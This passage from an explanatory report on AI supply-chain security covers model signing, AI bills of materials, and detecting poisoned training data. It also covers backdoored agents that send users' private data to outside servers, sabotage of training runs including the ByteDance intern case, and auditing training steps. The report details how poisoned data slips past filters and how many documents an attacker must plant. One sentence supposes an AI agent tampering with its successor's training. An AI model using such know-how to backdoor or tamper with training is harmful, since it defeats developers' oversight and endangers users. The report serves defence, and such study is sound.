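Developers may also ignore warnings. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched open-source code for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as of January 2026. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in use in at least one project, with references in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 code repositories. One flagged model that judges the sentiment of text had over 655,000 downloads, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it.

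To learn how developers used the models, the researchers converted 1,156 Python files into graphs and searched for recurring patterns. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance, and some developers had switched off the available protections. The method finds common habits, so it could miss a few careful projects. A flag means that a scanner found something dangerous in a model, such as a file that could run code, but it does not prove that an attacker put it there. Despite these limits, the study is good evidence that publishing a warning does not stop people from using a model.

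### Signed weights

A signature addresses a different danger, that someone replaces a genuine model with another. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format for such signatures. OpenSSF is a foundation for the security of open-source software. The signing program hashes every file in the model's package, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. One signature covers the whole manifest and is stored in a separate file, so publishers do not have to repackage the model.

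Publishers can sign models with their own long-term keys or through a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and the service records the signing in a public log. To verify the model, the user specifies whose signature to expect, because an impostor can also produce a valid signature, though not under the real publisher's identity.

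A signature would expose an edit like the one Microsoft made to fewer than ten artificial neurons, if the publisher signed the model before the edit and the user checked the signature afterwards. It would not help if the publisher made the edit. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches. A company that adapts a model should therefore verify the original first, record its hash, and sign the new version itself.

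A few large organisations have started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, as an adopter, but describes only a prototype there that signed models automatically during upload. The tools are ready to use, but these examples don't show that most publishers sign their models or that most users check the signatures.

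### Bills of materials and questions for suppliers

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets, models and software used to build a system. Software companies have used such lists for years to check whether a newly discovered flaw affects their products. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The entries fall into seven groups, covering the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The dataset entries include a hash, a licence, the origin and collection method, the processing steps and, for synthetic data, how the developer created it. The model entries include any earlier models from which the developer derived the current one.

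The G7 group calls these entries "minimum elements" but says they are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, consider this a serious weakness. They support bills of materials for AI but argue that a minimum should be something every supplier can provide and every customer can demand. Some of the 48 entries, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for two companies to fill in the same way. Friedman and Leiserson warn that without an agreed core, suppliers may collect too little information or spend money on information that does not reduce risk.

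The two dominant file formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, and both support models and data. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the open process that added 36 fields for AI and datasets to SPDX. Version 3.0, which includes those fields, was a draft international standard at ISO in mid-2026, and SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1 for review in January 2026. Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI (2025), requires at least SPDX 3.0.1 or CycloneDX 1.6 in its guideline for software bills of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which covers software in general, replaces a list from 2021.

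AI bills of materials can follow the required format and still leave out important information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) analysed about 97,500 bills of materials generated from models on Hugging Face and found that they had a valid structure and the required fields, but were only moderately complete. Descriptions of intended use, technical limitations and safety risks were often missing. The study checked whether fields had content, not whether the content was true, so its results may overstate how much accurate information the documents contain. A supplier can also enter "unknown" for a model's hash and still follow the G7 list.

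A buyer therefore has to ask about the contents. The official guidance supports at least these questions:

- Where did the training data come from, and can the supplier show dates, hashes and processing steps?
- How did the supplier filter the data for malicious or false material, and what did tests of the filters show?
- Which earlier models did the supplier build on, and which models wrote any synthetic data?
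- Who signs the model files, and how can the buyer verify that identity independently?
- How quickly will the supplier report a security incident or a change to the model?
- Does the contract give the buyer a right to audit the answers?

A large supplier may refuse some of these, especially for a product available only through an interface. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce the necessary investment. A refusal is still useful because the buyer learns which risks remain unchecked.

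### When malicious software had valid provenance

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of software packages belonging to Red Hat, a large open-source software company. The packages in this attack, known as Miasma, were JavaScript code on the public repository npm. They were not AI models, but they carried the kind of signed provenance that AI developers are now adopting.

The provenance followed SLSA, a set of specifications for proving how software was built. A typical SLSA record is a signed statement that a particular automated system built a package from a particular version of the source code. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attackers took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where Red Hat stores its code. They bypassed code review to add malicious changes, then started Red Hat's own build system. The system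 produced at least 32 infected packages, which together had about 80,000 downloads a week, and gave them valid SLSA provenance.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the hijacked account and the malicious code. The bulletin doesn't mention the signatures, so that detail depends on Unit 42's analysis. Red Hat removed the infected versions and found no sign that they had reached its products. Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026) reported that the malware was a worm that stole passwords and keys as it spread between machines.

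CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* describes an attack three weeks earlier in which 84 malicious versions of 42 packages also had valid provenance.

In both attacks, the signatures correctly identified the system that built the packages, even though the packages were malware. Provenance shows who produced something and how, but not whether it is clean. Likewise, if attackers took over a publisher's account and uploaded a backdoored model, a site that signs uploads automatically would sign it. A developer who poisoned the data, deliberately or unknowingly, could also produce a flawless provenance record. Someone has to inspect the examples to find out whether the data is clean.

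Better records could still have made Miasma harder to carry out. SLSA (2025) added a "Source Track" in November 2025, which covers how people write, review and manage source code. A customer who demanded proof of review as well as proof of the build might have rejected packages with unreviewed changes. A simpler precaution is to accept only versions whose hashes someone has already approved. Customers who did this would have stayed on the older, clean packages until they chose to update. NCSC-NZ recommends the same for models, with a register of the versions an organisation has tested and approved.

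## Can poisoned examples be found by screening the training data?

Developers screen training examples with filters. A filter scores how suspicious each example looks and flags those above a threshold. Its recall is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also raises the false positive rate.

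The filters that take the least compute look only at the text. Others take more compute and need a trained model. The last resort is to wait until a model behaves badly and trace the behaviour back to its source in the training data.

### Rules and statistical tests

Simple rules can reject text that contains known malicious strings, hidden characters or links to blocked sites. Developers also remove duplicates, which stops an attacker who posts one document thousands of times but not one who writes 250 different documents.

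Rules for code can be more detailed, because security companies already maintain lists of dangerous patterns. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested the free scanner Semgrep OSS on 1,200 short Python examples. The poisoned examples paired a normal description with insecure code that did the same job as the safe version, so there was no trigger to find. With 60 poisoned examples in the set, the scanner found 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones (58% recall, 30% precision). It flagged 91 examples when the whole set was clean. Improta still recommends scanning as a first step because it is fast and did better than the two more elaborate methods in the study.

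Statistical tests look for examples that differ from the rest. One compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran this test on data whose poisoned examples contained the made-up word "BadMagick". The test flagged every poisoned example and no clean ones. A trigger made of common words would be much harder to spot this way.

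Other tests use perplexity, the measure of unpredictability from the 250-document experiment. The random tokens in those documents would probably stand out. A program called ONION deletes individual words that make a sentence much less predictable. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on a question-answering model. On one set of questions, ONION reduced the success rate of three backdoors triggered by inserted words or sentences to 6% or less, but a fourth, triggered by a biblical writing style, still worked 93% of the time. On another set, all four worked more than 90% of the time. Deleting words also made the model's ordinary answers considerably less accurate.

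Attackers can also write poisoned examples that look normal by these measures. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that tests for unpredictable text and large training errors caught few poisoned examples at a false positive rate of 5%.

### Using a trained model's internal activity

A trigger may be a tiny part of an example, but a network that has learned the backdoor must respond to it strongly. Developers can therefore train a model on the suspect data, use its internal activity to find the poisoned examples, and train a new model on the rest.

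Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced one such method for image classifiers. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label, such as "bird", and record the network's representation of each, which is the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces.
3. Subtract the average representation for that label from each one.
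4. Find the direction in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector.
5. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, and remove those with the highest scores.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every label, then train a new network on the remaining examples.

The outlier score of example xᵢ is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the example's representation, R̄ is the average for its label and v is the direction from step 4. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, the average was (2, 1) and v was (0.6, 0.8). A clean image at (2.5, 1) would score (0.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)² = 0.09, while a poisoned image at (5, 5) would score (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)² = 25.

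Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one label at a time. In most of their main results, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after filtering. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation did not work on the pixels because ordinary photographs differ too much from each other. The trigger stands out inside the network because the network has learned that the trigger predicts the label.

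The developer must first estimate how many examples are poisoned. The method then removes one and a half times that number from every label, even labels with no poison. With an estimate of 250, it would remove 3,750 images across CIFAR-10's ten labels, and at least 3,500 of them would be clean.

The method also suits poison that makes up a fairly large share of the data. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if

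‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the groups' average representations, σ² is a limit on how much each group varies, and ε is the share of the data that is poisoned. The smaller that share, the further apart the groups must be. If it fell from 5% to 250 examples in a billion, the required distance would grow about 450 times. The method might still work at a shorter distance, but the proof would not guarantee it.

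Activation clustering sorts examples into groups instead of scoring them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) recorded the activity of a network's last hidden layer for every training example. They separated the records by label, compressed each one to ten numbers, and used a standard algorithm to split each label's records into two clusters.

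The algorithm always produces two clusters, even when the data is clean, so the developer must decide whether one of them is poisoned. A small cluster is suspicious, because when a label's data was clean, its examples tended to split fairly evenly. The most reliable check was to train a new model without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the examples in that cluster. If the new model gives one other label to more of these examples than it gives their original label, that suggests poison. For instance, if an attacker labelled stop signs as speed limits, the new model will often classify them as stop signs.

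Chen and colleagues separated almost all the poison from the clean data in sets of handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. For the reviews, they also listed the most common words in each cluster. Among reviews labelled negative, the smaller cluster was full of words such as "good" and "fun", along with the made-up signature that served as the trigger. A developer who found this would know what to test for in the finished model.

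But in these experiments, poison made up at least 10% of the affected label. Later tests on code were less encouraging. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of its attack scenarios. In one scenario, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4% of the time after filtering with better ones. The best settings depended partly on the poisoning rate, which a real developer would not know. Recall, the share of poisoned examples caught, was also a poor guide to whether the backdoor survived.

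Neither method worked well on poison without a trigger. When poison made up 20% of the data, spectral signatures found a quarter of it in Improta's best result, and half of the flagged examples were clean. One version of activation clustering flagged about 61% of a dataset that contained no poison.

Zhao and colleagues designed a newer method for fine-tuning data. It computes each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the weights. A poisoned example has to teach the model its normal task as well as the link between trigger and target behaviour, so they expected its gradient to be spread over more directions. They measured the spread with

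H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the relative strengths of the gradient's 16 main directions. H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong.

The method found every poisoned example in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with 10% of the data poisoned. On one of the datasets, the reported scores imply that it also flagged about 8% to 10% of the clean examples. All the attacks made the model add the same sentence, containing a malicious link, to its answers, so the results provide little evidence about subtler behaviours.

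### Review by a language model

A language model can read the examples and flag any that look suspicious, including for reasons that no fixed rule covers. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, a model found all the "BadMagick" examples, but it also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Another poisoned set contained innocuous-looking examples about Israeli dishes. When given a description of the attack, the model flagged all of them, while a word-frequency test found none.

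Real developers rarely have such a description, and filtering may fail even when they do. Draganov and colleagues also produced poisoned datasets that passed filters given full information about the attack, and these datasets affected models from several developers. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that outlier detectors and a language-model reviewer missed most of the poison in its tests.

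Reviewing examples one at a time can also miss a danger that appears only when they are combined. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a small set of poisoned examples failed to teach a backdoor by itself but succeeded when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. A developer who tested the suspicious examples separately could therefore wrongly conclude that they were harmless. This is another reason to doubt the NSA's advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones.

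### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Poisoned examples are easier to find once a developer has seen the model misbehave. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples contributed most to a particular output. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested several of these methods on fine-tuning sets built from 5,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. Given a prompt that triggered the backdoor, the best method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. Older methods based on gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar.

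*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes another approach, which narrows the search in stages. A program groups training files by their estimated influence on the model, discards groups that show no connection to the bad output, and repeats this until only the responsible files remain. The developer can then use provenance records to find other material from the same source.

These methods start from an example of the bad behaviour, which developers may not have, because a backdoor is designed to stay hidden until the trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers could instead choose a behaviour they particularly fear, such as writing insecure code, and search for training examples that might teach it. They consider this easier than finding every kind of poison, but still list it as an open problem.

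### Why accurate filters raise so many false alarms

When poison is rare, even an accurate filter flags far more clean documents than poisoned ones. If b is the base rate, meaning the share of the data that is poisoned, then

precision = (recall × b) / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

The table compares how a filter with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would perform on a large pretraining set and a small fine-tuning set.

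| | Pretraining set | Fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 100 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | about 248 | 99 |
| Clean documents flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | about 1 in 4,000 | about 9 in 10 |

Staff could check the 109 flagged fine-tuning examples in an afternoon. At one minute per document, one full-time reader would need about eight years to check the flagged pretraining documents. Improta's code scanner showed the same effect on a small scale. Its precision rose from 30% to 80% when the poisoned share rose from 5% to 20%, while its recall barely changed.

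Most filters make more mistakes than the one in this example. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal data such as images with captions, caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned items and wrongly flagged 5.4% of clean ones across 19 poisoned datasets. It did far better than the filters it was compared with, but at the same rates it would flag 54 million clean items in a set of a billion.

The developer could instead delete all the flagged documents without reading them. In the table's example, this would remove only 0.1% of the pretraining set and leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few for the attack to work. A filter can therefore help remove poison even when its precision is far too low to prove that any given document is malicious. The main drawback is that false positives may be concentrated in particular kinds of text, such as security research or rare languages,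 so the model could learn much less about them.

An attacker can respond to filtering by planting more poisoned documents. If the filter misses 1% of them, an attacker who wants 250 to survive must plant 25,000. That is a hundred times as many as without the filter, but still fewer than the 40,000 images that Carlini and colleagues could have controlled for $60.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. They assume a successful attack needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens, while Anthropic's page on the experiment gives about 420,000.

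| Share of poison the filter catches | Tokens to plant if 287,000 must survive | Tokens to plant if 420,000 must survive |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 29 million | 42 million |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 420 million |

Even the largest figure is 0.00042% of the training data, so the difference does not affect the conclusion that filters need extraordinary accuracy. But the calculation assumes that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the original experiment.

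Both calculations treat the filter's misses as random. But an attacker who finds a style of writing that the filter always misses needs to plant only 250 documents. An attacker who doesn't know how the filter works may have to plant many similar documents, and a large batch is easier to notice. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the details of filters secret and dividing the work between teams so that few insiders know the whole system. They acknowledge that this could slow the teams down and make the filters worse.

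### Tests on AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Developers often train agents on recordings of another model doing similar tasks. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested several defences on agents that had learned to send users' private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. They considered three ways for an attacker to cause this:

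- **Direct poisoning:** the attacker adds bad recordings to the fine-tuning data.
- **A backdoored base model:** the developer downloads a model that already has the backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **Environment poisoning:** the attacker plants misleading instructions in a web page or tool. The model making the recordings follows them, and the agent learns from the result.

They used two standard tests for agents. τ-Bench simulates customer service for shops and airlines, and WebArena involves tasks on websites. In τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, but 100 (2.5% of the training data) made the attack succeed 97% of the time. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as those trained on clean data.

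The researchers screened the training data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. Each cell in the table gives the share of poisoned examples flagged, then the share of clean examples flagged.

| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning, WebArena | Direct poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, WebArena | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
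| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

A filter that flags poisoned and clean examples equally often is no better than choosing at random, and most of these results are close to chance. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer service conversations naturally contain addresses and card details.

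AprielGuard's 69.3% detection rate is the one strong result, but it would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web examples. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attack, since 225 examples produced some malicious actions in their direct-poisoning experiment. But producing some malicious actions is a low standard, and they reached 99% success only with 454 examples. Their argument is stronger for τ-Bench, where the strictest filter would leave 158 poisoned examples and 100 had been enough.

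They also tried defences that work after training. Two runtime guardrails, which check an agent's inputs and actions while it is working, did little to stop the attacks. After the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model on clean data, attack success rates stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, clean fine-tuning almost eliminated a backdoor in Llama. The agents' backdoors may have been more persistent because the researchers had poisoned 25% or 50% of the data used to create them.

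Another defence, Watch the Weights, examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags tasks that activate those changes in an unusual way. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers say this happened because the clean examples they used to define normal activity differed from the test tasks. A developer whose examples were closer to real use might get fewer false alarms, but would need to know in advance how people will use the agent.

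General-purpose language models gave mixed results when they reviewed the agents' actions. GPT-5 mini caught every attack in WebArena without a false alarm, but in τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending data to a server can be a normal part of an agent's work, so a reviewer has to take into account what the user asked for and what the agent has already done.

### Data written by other models

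Even a perfect screener might miss poisoned synthetic data, because a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output looks innocuous and has nothing to do with the trait. This is called subliminal learning, and Banerjee and Aarne explain that it works only if both models derive from the same base model.

Developers therefore cannot approve synthetic data just by reading it. They also need to check the model that generated it and test the new model after training. Banerjee and Aarne advise particular care when developers train a model on its own output. Generating the data with a model from a different family should prevent subliminal learning as Banerjee and Aarne describe it, but some of Draganov and colleagues' poisoned data worked even when the two models came from different families.

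Environment poisoning can cause even a trustworthy model to produce poisoned recordings, if it reads a malicious web page while making them. The provenance record should therefore also include the pages and tools the model used. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new material throughout training, so developers have to review these records during the run.

### Testing a filter with planted samples

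A filter can stop working without anyone noticing. A software update might break it, or an insider might replace it with a weaker version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking for this by planting known bad samples that the filter should catch.

Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of a certain kind of poison. One team prepares 1,000 new samples of that kind, records them in a private list, and mixes them into the incoming data without telling the team running the filter which they are. About ten should get through, though the number would usually vary between four and 16 by chance. If 40 get through, something has probably changed, and the developer should compare the filter's code and settings with the last approved version.

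The samples should teach only harmless behaviour, such as replying with a nonsense phrase, in case one reaches the model. Before training begins, the first team uses its list to remove any samples the filter missed. Planting known clean samples too would show whether the filter has started discarding too much good data.

The samples also need to change regularly, because otherwise an insider could write a filter that catches only the old ones. Even with new samples, the test measures only how well the filter catches the kinds of poison the team thought to include.

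## What should be monitored while a model is being trained?

Even after the data has been screened, an employee or intruder with access to the training run could swap in other data, alter the code or settings, or change the model's weights directly. Developers already record a good deal about each run, mainly to catch faults before they waste computing time, and they can search these records for signs of tampering.

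### What each signal can show

At each training step, the program measures the model's error, called the loss, on a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. For a language model, the loss is usually the logarithm of perplexity, the measure used in the 250-document experiment. The size of the gradient indicates how large a change the batch calls for. At intervals, the developer saves a checkpoint, measures its validation loss (the loss on clean text kept out of training) and runs tests on it.

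| Signal | What it can show | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation loss | Damaged weights, scrambled data, badly wrong settings | A small backdoor |
| Gradient size | Unstable training, a batch very unlike the others | Poison that resembles ordinary examples |
| Hashes and order of data batches | Examples added, removed or moved after approval | Poison in the approved data |
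| Configuration and code changes | Who changed what, and when | Changes made outside the recorded system |
| Rewards | Sudden jumps, answers that exploit a flaw in the scoring | Harmful behaviour that also earns high rewards |
| Sampled outputs | Behaviour that appears often | Behaviour that needs an unknown trigger |
| Tests at each checkpoint | Lost abilities, general bias, the point at which a known behaviour began | Behaviour that no test looks for |

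Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every checkpoint, including tests of its weights, and keeping a signed record of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and results. If a developer later finds a bad behaviour in the finished model and has 64 checkpoints from the run, they can find where the behaviour began in six tests, provided it persisted once it appeared. They test the middle checkpoint, then repeatedly halve the remaining range. They can then use the logs to identify which data and code changes entered the run at that point.

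### Why a small backdoor hardly moves the loss

Crude changes to a model's weights are easy to detect. Adding random noise makes the model's predictions worse on almost all text, because nearly every output depends on the same weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers routinely record the validation loss at each checkpoint, so a sudden rise stands out against the earlier curve.

The training loss is an average, so a small backdoor barely changes it, just as it barely changes an overall test score. In the 250-document experiment, poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Even if the loss on every poisoned token were 10 higher than on clean ones, the average over the run would rise by only 0.000016. At the same gap, one poisoned document of 1,680 tokens in a batch of two million would raise that batch's loss by about 0.008, which normal variation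 between batches could easily hide. Clean validation text doesn't contain the trigger, so the validation loss is even less helpful.

A developer could log the loss of each example separately to avoid this averaging. But in the tests described in the previous section, large training errors were also a poor sign of poisoned data.

A jump in the loss does not prove tampering either, because large runs often go wrong by accident. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) cites Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Such frequent faults make it easier for a saboteur to pass off tampering as an accident.

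### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 for interfering with model training. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company said he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. It said its official projects were unaffected. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million, but ByteDance called reports of losses on that scale greatly exaggerated.

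ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling reviewed by Bloomberg and reported in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). It rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still open on 13 October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

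Tian admits interfering but disputes how much. In a podcast that month, he said he had used a script to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, because that intern was shutting down other people's work. He denied touching anyone else's experiments.

Several former colleagues then published a very different account under their own names. They allege that Tian disrupted two projects between March and July 2024 by altering training software the whole team shared. According to Huxiu's report of their statement, the sabotage looked like random software or hardware faults. The loss repeatedly shot up, while some logged values looked normal because he had altered the code that handled them. Staff in three cities worked shifts around the clock to find the cause, and Tian attended their meetings.

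These are one side's allegations. 凤凰网 confirmed that people who signed the statement had worked at ByteDance and on one of the projects, which supports the statement's authenticity but doesn't prove each claim in it. The sources agree that an insider deliberately disrupted training, but they differ on how long the disruption lasted, how he did it and how many people it affected. According to Huxiu, the former colleagues also allege that he left a hidden way to run commands through the team's shared storage. That would be a backdoor in the software, but none of the accounts describes a backdoor in a model.

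According to the colleagues' account, someone happened to notice altered data-loading code on one machine on 30 July. Apart from the machine's owner, only Tian appeared in its login records. If the account is accurate, checking the code and the logins exposed the cause within two days, after months of studying symptoms had failed to reveal it.

### Controls on what one person can change

Banerjee and Aarne say the people likely to attack a model include employees with personal grievances and those recruited by a foreign government. Such employees have legitimate access and know where monitoring is weak. Four controls make it harder for one employee to act alone.

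The first is restricted write access. OWASP recommends separate areas for collecting data, preparing it and training on it, with access only for people who need it. An engineer who trains models may need to read the data but rarely needs to change it. The same rule should cover shared software. If only a few administrators had been able to alter it, and a program had compared its hashes with an approved list before each run, the changes alleged at ByteDance would have been much harder to make and easier to find. The former colleagues also allege that Tian added noise to the weights of a model that another project depended on. Downloading a fresh copy fixed the problem, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would have revealed it sooner.

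Developers can also require two people to approve any change to the data, code or settings. Banerjee and Aarne extend this rule to data filters, and OWASP extends it to reward functions, which determine what a model earns points for in reinforcement learning. OWASP also advises having different people write, review and deploy each change. Requiring two people protects against stolen accounts as well as disloyal staff, because a thief would need to control two accounts. The rule works poorly if the second person approves changes without reading them, and it cannot stop two people who collude.

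Logs need to be stored where the people whose work they record can't tamper with them. The former colleagues say that the altered files carried false modification dates, so dates stored on the same machine would have misled an investigator. Banerjee and Aarne suggest storage that lets people add entries but not rewrite them. OWASP advises monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as those made outside office hours. Such an alert helps only if somebody follows it up, and many researchers work late for innocent reasons.

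As the last control, the company should approve the exact checkpoint it will release. The approval record should include the checkpoint's hash, who approved it, which tests it passed and how the model should behave. The release program then rejects any other file. Without this step, a company could test one checkpoint and release another. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to check periodically after release that the weights on the servers still match the approved hash.

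The former colleagues also allege that the image generator Tian offered for internal testing was an existing open-source model, not the one he was supposed to be training. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to this allegation when 凤凰网 published its report. A team can check for such a mismatch without relying on anyone's word by comparing the hash of the test model with that of the latest checkpoint.

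Because these controls slow people down, Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist them. They also warn that senior executives can often override security rules and pass off unusual access as a business need. A two-person rule that exempts the chief technology officer does not cover someone with a great deal of access. AI agents that write a company's training code need the same limits as human staff, because a model with unwanted goals could tamper with the training of its successor.

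### Repeating single training steps

Access rules do not show whether a person who is allowed to run the training really used the approved data. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a way to check this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. It involves a trainer, who runs the training, and an auditor, who might be the trainer's supervisor. One check works as follows:

1. The trainer and the auditor start from the same checkpoint, Wₜ.
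2. The trainer runs one step and hands over the new weights with a full recipe for producing them. The recipe lists the examples in the batch and their order, the model's structure, the settings, the random seeds and, where necessary, the software and hardware.
3. The auditor loads Wₜ and repeats the step from the recipe, but updates only the model's last layers. The minimum is the final layer, which gives each possible next token a score.
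4. The auditor compares the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if they differ too much.

The auditor accepts the step if

‖W_trainer − W_auditor‖₂ < ε

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. The auditor chooses the limit ε by repeating honest steps and measuring how much the results vary. Suppose the final layer had two weights, and the trainer reported (0.520, −0.310) while the auditor obtained (0.500, −0.300). The distance would be about 0.022. If honest repeats never differed by more than 0.001, the auditor would conclude that the trainer had not followed the recipe.

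The auditor can skip updating the earlier layers because the program calculates all of a step's updates from the old weights, so a change to an early layer affects the last layer only from the next step onwards. Skipping those updates saves much of the computation, so in the best case a check was three times as fast as a training step.

Seddik and colleagues tested the method while fine-tuning four small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned part of the batch to make the model either refuse legitimate requests or comply with harmful ones. When 10% of the batch was poisoned with the refusal backdoor, the models refused 16% to 56% of requests containing the trigger, depending on the model. With 25% poisoned, they refused 69% to 88%.

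Checking only the final layer revealed 10% poison in three of the four models. In the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was clear only at 50% unless the auditor checked several more layers. This miss was important because 10% poison had worked best in Llama.

The lowest share of poisoned data tested was 10%, although the paper's summary makes this sound like an upper limit by saying that the method works with "up to 10%" of the data poisoned. Larger shares were easier to detect, but it is unclear how well the method works with much smaller ones, such as one poisoned document in a batch of 1,000 (0.1%).

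The researchers also let the trainer secretly run up to three extra poisoned steps before reporting. This made the attack more obvious, and with three hidden steps the distance was more than three times as large as with one poisoned step. The method did worse when the auditor checked several steps at once, because the frozen early layers fell further behind the trainer's version with each step.

Checking every step would add at least a third to the computation, but Seddik and colleagues say that auditors can also check steps at random. If an auditor checks 5% of the steps, the extra computation could be less than 2%. The chance of checking at least one of k tampered steps is then

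1 − 0.95ᵏ

If an auditor checks 5% of training steps, and the trainer cannot predict which ones, the chance of catching at least one tampered step is 64% when 20 steps were tampered with and 92% when 50 were. A single tampered step would go undetected 95% of the time.

The method cannot detect poisoned data already in the approved batch, because the auditor would train on it too. It is also poorly suited to training adapters, which usually leaves the final layers unchanged. The researchers have not tested it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or large models.

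### Why exact repetition is difficult

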